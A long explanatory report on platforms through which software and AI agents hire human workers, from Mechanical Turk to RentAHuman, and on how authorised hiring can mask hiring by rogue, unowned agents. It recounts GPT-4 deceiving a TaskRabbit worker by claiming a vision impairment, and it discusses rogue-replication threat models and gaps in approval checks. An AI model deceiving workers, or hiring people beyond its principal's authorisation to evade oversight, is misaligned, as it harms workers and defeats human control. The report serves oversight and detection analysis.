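# Services that let AI agents hire people, and how authorised hiring can hide hiring by rogue agents

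## What it means for an AI agent to hire a person, and why it might be a warning sign

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. Some of these tools let an agent find a human worker, send instructions and pay for the result. Usually the agent does this because a user wanted an errand done. But some people who study how AI systems might slip out of human control list recruiting humans among the things to watch for, because an agent with no owner would have its own uses for human workers. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these cases apart, which limits what they can learn from seeing an AI hire somebody.

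### How an agent hires someone

The AI model inside an agent only proposes actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a model together with the software around it, which carries out those actions, reports the results back to the model, and manages the agent's credentials, cost limits and approval steps. The agent's ability to hire people comes from this software, so it depends on access to accounts and a means of payment rather than on how capable the model is.

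An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who answers for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper on agents that hire people, compares this relationship to that between a landlord and the estate agent who rents out the property. AI can also delegate work to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that software in ride-hailing and logistics already allocates people's work and decides its order. When an agent hires someone for its user, a person instructs a program, and the program instructs a worker who may never learn who made the original request.

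Take an invented but ordinary case. A woman is travelling, and a parcel is sitting in a station locker that she can't get to. She asks her agent to have someone move it to an office. The agent connects to a marketplace for errands through an API, an interface through which one program gives instructions to another without using a web page. Or it connects through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI tools connect to outside services. It searches for workers near the station and posts this:

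> Collect a parcel from locker 14 at the station, using the code below. Leave it at the front desk of 8 Mill Street before 18:00 and send a photo of it on the desk. Pays $30.

The agent then puts the $30 into escrow, where a third party holds it until the requester (the party that posted the task) accepts the work. A worker takes the job, moves the parcel and uploads the photo. The agent checks the photo against the instructions and tells the marketplace to release the money.

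Real services follow much the same order. HCAMag's *AI's latest side hustle* describes agents searching for workers, posting tasks, setting requirements and checking completion before they release payment on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site offers an API, an MCP server and escrow. On ordinary freelance platforms, Krook notes, the user has to hand over a card number or a login before any of this can happen, so a normal hire starts with a human who has an account. The worker doesn't necessarily see that human, though, and Zhu and Cai note that MCP makes it easier for programs to work together without establishing that anyone properly delegated the task.

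### Why an AI that nobody controls might need workers

The most obvious thing an AI lacks is a body. Krook argues that an agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving, carrying things and meeting other people, as well as their senses (his example is asking a courier whether the food smells bad). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead describes a scenario in which an unleashed system gains a physical foothold by hacking humanoid robots. Hiring people seems more feasible in the near term, since they are already everywhere and don't have to be hacked. But they have to be paid, they remember what they did, and they can go to the police.

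An AI also has no legal identity. The law treats it as software or property, so it can't open a bank account or sign a lease in its own name. It may not need a bank account to hire someone, though, because it could pay a worker who accepts cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to swap for goods and services that acquiring it is almost the same as acquiring resources. To sign a contract or show a passport, an agent with no owner would probably still need a forgery or a willing human.

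Websites also use checks to keep software out. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested agents built on the models of the time and found that they often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers. One gave up on a web-hosting company when it met a security check. Agents have become far better at using websites since then, so the 2023 failures are weak evidence of which checks would stop one now. An agent still needs a person to pass a check that requires a live face or an identity document.

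In the best-known case of an AI hiring someone, testers watched OpenAI's GPT-4, before its release, get a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to separate humans from software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, present the case as a system working out on its own that deception was the best strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), drawing on the testers' own account, reports that the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit login and explicitly suggested hiring a worker. The lie is still worth knowing about, but the episode is close to worthless as evidence that an AI will recruit people unprompted.

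### What the threat models assume about hiring

A threat model is an account of what might cause harm and by what route. For AI without an owner, the usual starting point is the work of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In their 2023 report for METR, Kinniment and colleagues defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do all of the following without help:

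- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve them
- notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

Hiring people is not on the list. It appears later among the harms that a large population of copies could do, where "paying humans to commit crimes" is grouped with ransomware and blackmail as a fairly low-tech threat that becomes serious at scale. It also comes up in one of the twelve test tasks, which was to count the dogs in a picture. The testers expected agents to succeed either by using image-recognition tools or by handing the job to humans, but none of the four agents succeeded. In this account, hiring people is useful to an agent and might later help it do harm, but an agent could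 meet the whole definition without employing anyone.

An AI can also meet the definition without escaping, for example if someone leaks or steals its weights and the system then starts operating independently.

METR published a fuller "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a distinct class of threat in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. This threat has become much more technically realistic. In the paper's experiments at Palisade Research, publicly available models broke into deliberately weak test servers and set up working copies of themselves. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic first treated it as a reason to tighten safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint, and in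 2026 dropped it from its thresholds for stricter safeguards. OpenAI moved it into a research category that no longer holds up releases.

An AI that is able to do any of this may not try it unprompted. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is mildly reassuring about the models of those years, but less so about later ones, which developers are training to pursue longer goals with less supervision.

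*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest to describing this kind of hirer when it discusses a population of agents that outlives its original task and keeps running "without any principal's authorisation". It suggests that organisations limit cumulative spending, which would stop an agent from hiring with its owner's money but not with money it had found elsewhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that monitoring an AI's API calls or shutting down servers stops working once the AI can replicate reliably. If that is right, the traces an agent leaves in the world, such as job postings, become more valuable for detecting it.

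*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes what outsiders could observe if an AI escaped control, but its table of twelve observable traces does not include hiring. The paper's power-seeking agent accumulates labour, along with computing power, finance, energy and physical infrastructure. In the scenario written for that agent, however, it hires nobody and relies on stolen credentials, plausible requests for computing power, and cryptocurrency from automated bug reports. According to the paper, as of June 2026 nobody had confirmed a real case on which to test its methods.

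Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, list recruiting people among the warning signs to watch for in AI agents. They borrow a method that intelligence services developed in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop build-ups. The method separates indicators, which are things to watch for, from indications, which are evidence that those things are happening. One of their seven indicators is "unauthorized resource acquisition". Its examples include "recruiting human assistance", and the fuller definition adds "through manipulation".

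The proposed warning sign is specifically recruitment that nobody authorised, and a job posting doesn't show whether anybody authorised it. The other suggested signs are odd API calls, unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions and attempts to move data out. Most of these would show up in the logs of whoever runs the agent or its servers, but a worker reading a job posting about a parcel would see none of them.

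### One errand, four kinds of hire

The parcel example shows why. Suppose first that the agent drafts the posting and shows it to the travelling woman with the price, and she taps "confirm". This is an approved hire, meaning that a person saw and confirmed it before the agent made it.

Now suppose she runs a small business and has given the agent $500 a month for deliveries. The agent sees the locker deadline coming and posts the job while she is asleep. Nobody reviewed this hire, but it falls within a budget and purpose that she set, so it is a standing-authority hire. Authorised hiring includes both approved and standing-authority hires. An authorised errand can still be part of a crime. The parcel could contain stolen goods that the woman knows about, in which case the problem lies with her, the principal, and the agent is under control. Much of Krook's paper concerns workers who unwittingly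 carry out part of a crime.

In another version, she asked only what a courier would cost, and the agent hired one. This is an overstepping hire, in which an agent has a principal but goes beyond what the principal allowed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists the main ways an agent can overstep: using a permission nobody granted, spending past a budget, or carrying on after the permitted time ends. The woman can still find the charge on her card, complain and switch the agent off.

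Finally, suppose there is no woman. The company that launched the agent closed months ago, but a copy still runs on rented servers and pays from a cryptocurrency wallet. The parcel contains a phone that the agent will use to receive sign-up codes. This is a rogue hire, meaning a hire by an agent that no person or organisation controls or answers for.

The worker gets the same message every time, with the same locker, desk and $30 in escrow. Naming an owner in the posting wouldn't help much. Krook reproduces a real listing that begins "My human David needs someone" and asks for a cold Pepsi at the door of Soho House in Barcelona on the evening of 13 February 2026. An agent could write that sentence whether or not David existed, although the worker on this errand was at least supposed to meet him at the door.

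Some cases are hard to classify. Krook considers an anonymous user whose intentions are unknown, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* includes an owner who refuses to take responsibility for what an agent did. Both would look like rogue hires to a worker or an investigator, even though somebody launched the agent and may still be giving it orders. Because people have many reasons to hide, failing to find a principal is weaker evidence of a rogue agent than it seems.

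If the four kinds look alike from outside, what an observer can learn from seeing an AI hire someone depends on three things. The first is whether such a hire is a good signpost, an observation chosen in advance because it would suggest that a particular danger is growing. The second is the base rate, the share of all cases that are of the kind being looked for, before anyone examines a particular one. A single hire proves little if nearly all hires are errands for travellers. The third is the presence of confounders. Strictly, these are common causes that make two things rise together, as when cheaper and more capable agents could increase both ordinary and rogue hiring. Loosely, they are innocent explanations, such as a woman who can't get to her locker.

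## Software that hired people before 2026

Programs that aren't AI agents can also hire people. From November 2005, a developer with an Amazon account and a few dollars could write a script that posted a task, waited for a stranger to do it and paid them for the result. Most of the hiring arrangements that agents now use date from the following twenty years, as does the first evidence about how much a worker or an outsider can find out about whoever is behind a job.

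### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk was a website where people did small online tasks for small payments, such as labelling a photograph or transcribing a snippet of audio. Silberman and Irani, in *Operating an employer reputation system*, trace it to duplicate entries in Amazon's catalogue, which appeared when many vendors uploaded the same product. Amazon's engineers couldn't write software that reliably spotted the duplicates, so they built a site where employees could pick them out in spare moments. They later opened it to outside workers and customers and added a way to pay. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human chess master hidden inside.

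Customers could post tasks through a web page, but Amazon pitched the service at programmers. In Amazon Web Services' *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), the company observed that people usually ask computers to do things, and proposed reversing this, so that a program could ask a human to do a task and return the result. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, who both worked for Amazon, described the procedure in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers. One of their examples is the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" A requester would get it answered like this:

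1. The requester writes the task and sets a price, which can be as low as one cent. The requester can also demand a qualification, such as being able to read French.
2. The requester deposits enough money with Amazon to pay for all the work, plus a 10% fee.
3. The requester's program sends the task through the API and gets back an identifier for it. Workers can see the task immediately.
4. Workers find the task on the site, accept it and submit their answers. The requester can ask for answers from several people, and Amazon makes sure that nobody answers the same task twice.
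5. The program keeps checking until the answers are in, then compares them. If it asked for five answers and three people have said there is a dog, it can settle on that.
6. The program approves the work. According to Amazon Web Services' *ApproveAssignment*, this one command pays the worker and also pays Amazon its fee.

The program hired people in much the same way as it would send a request to another computer. A person still had to open the account, write the software and deposit money, but the program could then keep hiring until the deposit ran out, and nobody had to look at the individual tasks. In this report's terms, these were standing-authority hires, with the deposit as the budget.

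The program could manage people as well as recruit them. Silberman and Irani give the example of a photo-tagging job that goes to two workers. If their answers match, the software pays both. If the answers differ, it posts the job a third time, perhaps at a higher price and for a better-qualified worker. It then pays the workers in the majority and counts the other answer as wrong, so that worker gets nothing. Amazon held the money in the meantime, like an escrow service, but refused to settle disputes. A requester could reject work for any reason and still use it.

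Amazon checked that each request carried a signature that only someone with the account's secret key could compute. Barr and Cabrera said this gave Amazon a high degree of confidence that requesters were acting on their own behalf. But a valid signature shows only that the sender had the key. It would look the same whether the request came from a person who had just pressed a button, a script that had been running unattended for a month, or a thief who had copied the key. Platforms have the same problem today with agents that hire through an API key.

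### Workers as a step in a program

Most early customers posted big batches of independent tasks, such as a thousand images to label. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that use one worker's answer to decide what to ask the next. In its opening example, a script asks five workers in turn for something fun to do in New York City, showing each of them the ideas so far. It then has other workers vote on pairs of ideas until it has ranked the list. The programmer requests an idea or a vote with a line of code, as if it were an ordinary calculation.

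People are slow and cost money. If a script that hires them fails halfway through, running it again from the start would mean paying twice for the same work. TurKit avoided this by saving the result of every paid step in a database. When the script reached a question that nobody had answered yet, it stopped. TurKit later ran it again from the top, filling in the saved answers until it reached something new. TurKit's voting function also saved money by asking three people first and paying for more votes only if they disagreed.

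Over a year, Little and colleagues ran 20 experiments this way, paying $364.85 for 29,731 pieces of work, a little over a cent each. One-cent tasks got their first answer in four minutes on average, and in seven seconds at the fastest. In one experiment, workers deciphered a passage so blurred that nobody could have read it alone. Each worker saw the previous guesses and improved on them, and by the twelfth round they had every word but one. Many CAPTCHAs of the time were distorted text, so a program could already solve this kind of test by paying a few strangers pennies to work on it in turn.

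TurKit scripts could run unattended once their programmers had tested them in a free practice version of the site. But the programmer decided in advance when the script would hire someone. The method required this, because a script that made its paid calls in a different order on the second run would no longer match its saved answers. Anyone could read the script to check whether a particular hire was intended. An AI agent decides when to hire as it runs, so the same check requires the user's instructions and a log of what the agent did, and an outsider usually has neither.

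Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built a related system, *Soylent*, into Microsoft Word. It involved the user more directly in each hire. A writer could select a paragraph and press a button to have Mechanical Turk workers shorten or proofread it. Because proofreading cost money, the software didn't send out any work until the user asked for it. This comes close to an approved hire, although the user approved a service rather than particular workers or tasks.

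Bernstein and colleagues also had to deal with bad work in Soylent, estimating that about 30% of the results on open-ended tasks were poor. One worker, given a paragraph full of mistakes, corrected a single character. The researchers therefore had one group of workers find the problems, another fix them and a third vote on the fixes. Like the majority rule, this let a program get usable work from people of unknown reliability without a human manager. An agent that nobody was directing would face the same problem, and researchers had published workable solutions by 2010.

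### What workers could learn about requesters

The name on a Mechanical Turk task didn't have to identify the client. Silberman and Irani report that LinkedIn used an intermediary to get business cards transcribed, and the tasks appeared under the name "Oscar Smith". A Google speech-recognition project went by "Project Endor". Other requesters, such as CrowdFlower, posted work for many different clients. Workers could therefore do a job without knowing which company wanted it. Uninformative or invented names on job postings were normal long before AI agents, so they are poor evidence that something is wrong now.

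In 2008, the same two researchers began asking workers what a workers' bill of rights should contain. Irani and Silberman report in *Turkopticon* that 35 of the 67 people who replied felt that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. So the pair built Turkopticon, a browser extension that showed workers' reviews next to each requester's name. Workers rated requesters on how well they communicated, how generously they paid, how fairly they judged work and how promptly they approved it. By January 2016, workers had written 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters.

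These reviews were useful. Silberman and Irani cite an experiment by economists who found that requesters with good reputations paid about 40% more per hour in practice than those with neutral or bad ones, and attracted workers nearly twice as fast. But the reviews measured how an account had behaved, so an unattended program that paid well and on time would have earned excellent ratings. Some requesters also wrote flattering reviews of themselves. Amazon collected its own statistics on requesters but didn't share them with outsiders at the time Barr and Cabrera wrote about the service.

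The communication rating came closest to showing whether a human was there, but many human requesters never replied. Dahn Tamir, who posted work on a large scale, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid, so the work had to run "on autopilot". The head of a crowdsourcing start-up said his team treated complaints mainly as a sign that their software might need adjusting, and rarely went back to change a decision. A worker who heard nothing could conclude only that the requester was busy or indifferent. Today a reply doesn't show that a human is there either, since an AI agent can answer every message politely within seconds.

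A platform could see more than a worker could. Silberman and Irani cite a 2015 study in which 10% of requesters posted 98% of the tasks, so Amazon could have checked nearly all the work on the site by looking into a few thousand accounts. But a new requester with odd intentions would probably have been among the tens of thousands of small accounts that posted the other 2%.

### Abuse on ordinary platforms

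People used these marketplaces for abuse from early on, often posting the kinds of jobs that a rogue agent might need done. Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues studied this abuse in *Dirty Jobs*, using more than seven years of data from Freelancer.com, where clients post projects and freelancers bid for them. They also advertised their own jobs to see what they could buy. According to Krebs on Security, a site that covers online crime, the data included more than 84,000 jobs, of which 65–70% appeared legitimate, such as web programming. The rest mostly involved registering and verifying accounts, selling friends and followers on social networks, manipulating search rankings, and posting ads or sending bulk mail.

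On Freelancer.com around 2011, a buyer could get a thousand phone-verified Gmail accounts for $300, or a thousand Facebook "friends" for $26. Sellers relied on a lot of manual labour to provide them. The buyers were people, so anyone who treated jobs for verified accounts as a sign of rogue AI would have raised only false alarms. An AI agent with money and no owner might well have tried to buy an email account in 2023, though, because the agents METR tested that year often failed to open one themselves.

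The same research group studied the paid solving of CAPTCHAs, which businesses were by then selling in bulk. *Understanding the role of outsourced labor in web service abuse* (Motoyama, 2011) concluded that CAPTCHAs do tell humans from software. But so many people were willing to solve them for low wages that they added only a small cost for an abuser. The same seems true of other checks that only a human can pass. Software with money can hire someone to show a live face or sign at the door, so these requirements keep out only software that can't pay.

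Abuse was more prominent on some other sites. *Serf and Turf* (Wang, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) examines "crowdturfing", in which customers pay crowds of workers to imitate spontaneous public support or spread spam. MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Industry Dupes Social Media Users* (2011) describes what the researchers found on Chinese crowdsourcing sites as a multimillion-dollar industry that paid hundreds of thousands of people. The researchers also found signs that ethically questionable jobs dominated similar sites in the United States. Governments hired people for similar work too. In 2013, news media reported that propaganda officials in Vietnam had hired a thousand people to post comments supporting the government.

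Researchers later claimed that about 90% of tasks on crowdsourcing sites were crowdturfing. This can't be true of every site, since about two thirds of the jobs on Freelancer.com looked legitimate. The rate of abuse evidently depended heavily on the marketplace studied. Researchers also had to judge a job's purpose from its posting, without seeing what the client meant to do with the result. Both cautions apply to the abusive listings that auditors found on RentAHuman in 2026.

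Wang and colleagues also pointed out that many security systems assumed malicious activity came from automated programs, so they were likely to miss the same activity when people were paid to do it. A paid worker who posts a fake review on a social network is a human using a normal browser, and the review would look the same to the network if an AI had paid the worker.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

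By 2023, programs had been hiring people for nearly twenty years, and abusers had been paying people to solve CAPTCHAs for much of that time. The famous test in which GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA was new in that a language model conducted the conversation with the worker.

OpenAI published the episode in its documentation for GPT-4 in March 2023. The testers, from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, wanted to know whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. They had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, which left a record of how it came to claim a vision impairment. When the worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot, the model wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse.

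The testers supplied the login and suggested hiring a worker, and a researcher carried out the actions GPT-4 proposed because it couldn't yet operate a website by itself. If this counts as a hire by an AI, it was an approved one, and the people responsible for the model watched every step.

The lie is the most interesting part of the test because the published accounts don't mention anyone telling GPT-4 to deceive the worker. It showed that a model of that generation could invent a plausible cover story when a worker became suspicious, and that asking "are you a robot?" offered little protection. Since it was a single conversation, it didn't show how often this would happen. It also didn't show that GPT-4 could have opened an account and paid for the work without help. Overall, the testers found the model ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself, but that finding received far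 less attention than the CAPTCHA.

Later models can do much of what the researchers did for GPT-4, including operating websites, so GPT-4's limits are weak evidence of what an agent could do now. The worker's position has changed less. In 2023 the worker had only a message, a task and a price to judge the job by, and received a false answer when they asked a sensible question.

### Asking a supervisor and hiring a stranger

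In 2024 and 2025, a few start-ups began selling ways for AI agents to contact people. One of them, HumanLayer, which the start-up investor Y Combinator backed in late 2024, grew out of its founder Dexter Horthy's work on an agent that would tidy up company databases by deleting tables nobody had queried for 90 days. According to HumanLayer's launch post, he and his colleagues weren't comfortable letting an AI delete tables unsupervised, so they added a human approval step.

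This became the first of the product's two main functions, called "require approval". A developer attaches it to an action, such as emailing a customer. When the agent tries to send the email, the software holds it and contacts a person, for example through the workplace chat service Slack. The email goes out only if the person agrees. If they refuse, the model receives their feedback. HumanLayer stressed that the check was part of the tool, so it would still work if the model made a mistake or misunderstood its instructions.

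The second function, "human as tool", lets the agent ask someone for advice or an opinion. HumanLayer's *Human as Tool* describes three steps: the software creates a request, pauses the agent until the person responds, and passes the reply back to the model. With this function, the model decides whether to ask. It could draft an email and ignore a colleague's advice on the wording, or not ask anyone at all. A developer could combine the two functions, for example by letting the agent ask for comments on a draft and then requiring approval before it sends the email.

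Only "require approval" can be relied on to stop an agent, though it has gaps. It covers only the actions the developer attached it to, so an agent that can also use a web browser might be able to send the email another way. The person might also approve things without reading them. It could still be very useful for hiring. If a developer attached it to the function that books a courier, and the agent had no other way to book one, a person would have approved every courier it hired, and there could be a record of who approved each one.

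With either function, the person at the other end was normally someone the developer had chosen in advance, such as a colleague or the agent's own user. By contrast, Futurepedia's *Payman*, a directory entry from March 2025, describes Payman as a marketplace where an AI could find people to do tasks it couldn't do itself and pay them in ordinary money or cryptocurrency. The suggested uses included paying experts to review code and having an AI write a marketing plan and then pay influencers to carry it out. Customers could set budgets and spending limits from a dashboard. This is a standing-authority arrangement like Mechanical Turk's, but with a more adjustable limit in place of the deposit. The service was still in beta with a limited number of users, so there was probably little hiring of this kind through Payman at the time.

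HumanLayer has since changed its business. Y Combinator's *HumanLayer* lists it as an active three-person company that now sells a coding environment and a shared online workspace for software engineers. Payman's early marketplace matters mainly because it combined most of what later services would offer, a year before marketplaces for agents attracted wide attention.

Companies can describe either kind of product as keeping a "human in the loop", a phrase that HumanLayer used in its launch slogan. This obscures the difference between asking one's own supervisor, which is oversight, and hiring a stranger, which is delegation. An agent has to stop if its supervisor refuses, but if a courier refuses, it can offer the job to another courier. Workers on Mechanical Turk were even further from supervising the system, because a worker who disagreed with the majority could go unpaid.

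Payman's example of an expert reviewing an agent's code is harder to classify. If the agent chose the reviewer, wrote the instructions and decides whether to pay, the reviewer's objections are only advice. The review would be oversight if the principal had hired the expert and the code couldn't go live without the expert's consent. A log entry showing that an agent "consulted a human" therefore doesn't show whether anyone was in charge of the agent, since the human might have been a stranger taking orders from it.

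Amazon's Augmented AI service sent the output of AI systems to humans for review, and customers could choose Mechanical Turk workers to do the checking. That option ended with Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

Amazon's only stated reason for the closure was that it had made an assessment. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that the platform had been declining for years as workers moved to competitors. Krista Pawloski, who had worked on the site since 2008 and organises with Turkopticon, said that some people still worked on it almost full time. It is unclear how many workers the platform had. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000, a figure the company had used since 2011, but estimates collected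 by Silberman and Irani put the number of active workers nearer 50,000.

The Next Web cites a 2023 study by academics in Switzerland, which estimated that as many as 46% of those workers were getting AI to help with their tasks. A program that paid for a human answer could easily have received one that another program generated and a worker submitted.

Programs that used Mechanical Turk, the first large marketplace where the employer could be software, have had to find workers elsewhere. Freelance platforms such as Upwork now offer connections for AI assistants. Amazon is keeping Mechanical Turk transaction histories available to former users until 28 January 2027. After that, it will be much harder for anyone outside the company to work out who hired whom there.

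## Marketplaces built for agents to hire people, from February 2026

RentAHuman had been offering human workers to software for eight months when Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in September 2026. It was meant for AI agents that unexpectedly need a person partway through a task, for example to look at a shop or pick up a parcel.

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, created the site in a day and a half by having AI write the code. He launched it on 1 February 2026 with Patricia Tani, whom he had met at the University of British Columbia, as Becher recounts in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026). The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called it "probably just a gimmick". This was reasonable, since one of the first listings offered $5 for photos of things an AI might find fascinating or confusing. Liteplo said "real companies" were already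 using the site, but he worked for one of them, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026).

Y Combinator nevertheless accepted RentAHuman into its spring 2026 batch of start-ups. The three-person company reports in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* that it has collected data for AI and robotics companies and is experimenting with an AI-managed laundromat.

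### How an agent hires through RentAHuman

RentAHuman publishes a software package that connects agents to the site through MCP. According to the package's instructions, which Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces, an agent can hire someone like this:

1. The agent opens an account by giving a name and an email address, and immediately gets an API key. It doesn't need a human operator to do this. Alternatively, it can generate a short pairing code, which its operator types into the site to link the agent to them.
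2. It searches for workers by skill, price or name. It can message one of them directly or post a bounty, a public listing with a stated payment, and wait for applications. One bounty can hire up to 500 people.
3. It reads the applications and accepts one or more. The site can notify the agent whenever someone applies or sends a message, so it doesn't have to keep checking.
4. The site sends back a link to a payment page, where the operator pays the money into escrow. Enterprise accounts skip this step and pay once they have confirmed that the work is done.
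5. The worker does the job and the agent releases the money. If the agent does nothing, the worker gets paid automatically, two days after the deadline in the example given. An agent that is unhappy with the work can open a dispute, which freezes the money until RentAHuman's staff decide.

Each reply from the site also includes the next command, so an agent can get through the process without being good at planning.

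The payment page is the step most likely to involve a human. An operator who opens the page, sees what the job is and pays for it has made an approved hire. But an agent with a browser and a card number might be able to fill in the page itself, and with an enterprise account, nobody has to fill it in beforehand. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a profile of the site's API from July 2026, also lists payment in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and controls on wallet spending. With those controls, an operator could set a budget and leave the agent to make standing-authority hires.

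Other companies' agents can connect too. Sazabi's *RentAHuman*, a setup guide for customers of one such agent, warns that a RentAHuman key lets the agent hire workers and trigger payments. It advises customers to keep the connection read-only unless they intend the agent to act. A customer who turns off the read-only setting may never see the individual hires.

RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for the agent's actions and for paying anyone the agent hires, according to the French technology site Clubic. For escrow payments, the company adds an 18% fee to the client's bill, so the client pays $118 for a job that pays the worker $100. The company presents itself as an intermediary and leaves tax and insurance to the people involved.

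The rule that the client is responsible for the agent assumes there is a client. An agent whose owner had disappeared could still supply a name and an email address, so registration doesn't establish that there is anyone to hold responsible. The agent might run into limits later, since what an account can do seems to depend partly on whether it is paired with an operator or verified. It would also need some way to pay.

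The site screens workers to some extent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) is by an Iranian lawyer who signed up out of curiosity and learned during registration that bounties were not available in his country.

By December 2026, the company was also seeking human customers. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, invites visitors to hire people to advertise with signs on busy corners, compare designs or test an app. Customers can pick a worker themselves or let their AI agent do it. At least some of the site's more businesslike work isn't open to ordinary agents, because the package for agents leaves out the long-running data-collection programmes, which are reserved for a partner with special access.

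### Hundreds of thousands of workers and very few jobs

RentAHuman has always advertised how many people have signed up, but early reports gave reason to doubt that the number meant much. When the site claimed over 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*. Only 13% of users had connected a cryptocurrency wallet, which they then needed to get paid.

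| Date in 2026 | Workers claimed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | over 70,000 | Gadget Review |
| 11 February | nearly 392,000 | Teletica |
| 11 March | over 590,000 | Becher |
| July | over 776,000 | JURIST |
| 3 December | over 787,000 | RentAHuman |

The total grew by about 200,000 in the month to 11 March, but by only about 11,000 between July and December. An undated Clubic article puts it above 800,000, so these figures are probably approximate.

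The site had far fewer jobs than registered people. By 11 March it had received more than four million visits, and Becher reports that it had 11,300 open bounties. Tani confirmed that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. That is less than one job for every hundred people registered.

Even the number of open bounties overstated the demand for workers. About a week after the launch, Joe Wilkins of the news site Futurism found that people had overrun the part of the site where agents were supposed to post tasks. TV BUS's *Intenté convertirme en empleado de una IA*, a reporter's account of looking for work there in the early weeks, describes jokes and posts from hairdressers seeking clients and people seeking a Valentine's date. Some listings came from AI models, including one that Claude labelled as a test, telling people not to apply. The reporter counted about 11,500 listings, but only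 eight were from the previous 24 hours and just over a hundred from the previous week.

Liteplo's profile on Y Combinator's site claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of the launch. This probably isn't evidence that agents were paying for work, because "recurring revenue" usually means subscriptions, and the only subscription that Becher mentions is a $9.99 monthly charge for verified accounts, which workers could buy to improve their chances. About 2,000 workers paying it would account for the whole sum, so RentAHuman's first significant customers may have been people hoping to be hired.

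Similar marketplaces include Human Pages, GoHireHumans and a Russian service called RentHuman. On Human Pages, agents can search for people by skill, location or equipment and send them job offers. Agents get full access as soon as they register, according to the site's listing on Glama, a directory of MCP tools. There is little sign that many agents have registered. Socket's *humanpages* recorded 32 downloads of the site's agent package in a week, less than half as many as the week before. This isn't a count of users, because agents can connect in other ways and some of the downloads were probably automated.

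Unlike RentAHuman's standard accounts, RentHuman uses a prepaid balance, according to its listing on Glama. The requester tops up the balance in USDT, another cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and the agent posts tasks that are paid from it. The site adds a 20% fee. As with the deposit on Mechanical Turk, a person may have put the money in, but nobody has to visit a payment page for each job.

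### What happened to people who looked for work

Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered himself for hire on RentAHuman in February 2026. He asked for $20 an hour and got no messages, then cut his rate to $5 and still got none. He then began applying for bounties. Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* and The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describe what happened.

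The first bounty offered $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, and he never got a reply. The second offered $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, the AI company. An agent called Adi accepted him almost immediately, but he then found out the delivery was a marketing stunt for an AI start-up. When he stopped replying, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours, sometimes half an hour apart, and started writing to his work email address. His last attempt was a job putting up flyers at 50 cents each. His contact changed the meeting place while he was in a taxi on the way there, and when he arrived, the flyers weren't ready.

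Rogers earned nothing in two days, and every task he tried was advertising for AI start-ups. His experience is a small sample from the site's first weeks, when an AI employer was still novel enough for companies to use it to get attention. Adi's messages suggest that software was doing at least some of the managing, but the idea for the flower delivery came from people with something to sell. As Becher summarises Rogers's account, start-up founders were closely supervising bots that were supposed to be autonomous.

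In March, a content creator named Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez released a lobster into the sea and filmed it for a bot called Klawfman. Futurism reports that the bot announced it had released his $270 from escrow, while Alvarez complained that he had spent two days on the job and hadn't been paid. The people who ran the bot said they had sent the money, and suggested that RentAHuman might be at fault because it "barely works for human users". According to Futurism, none of the job was strictly automated. There were clearly people behind the AI employer, but it was still unclear whether Alvarez had been paid.

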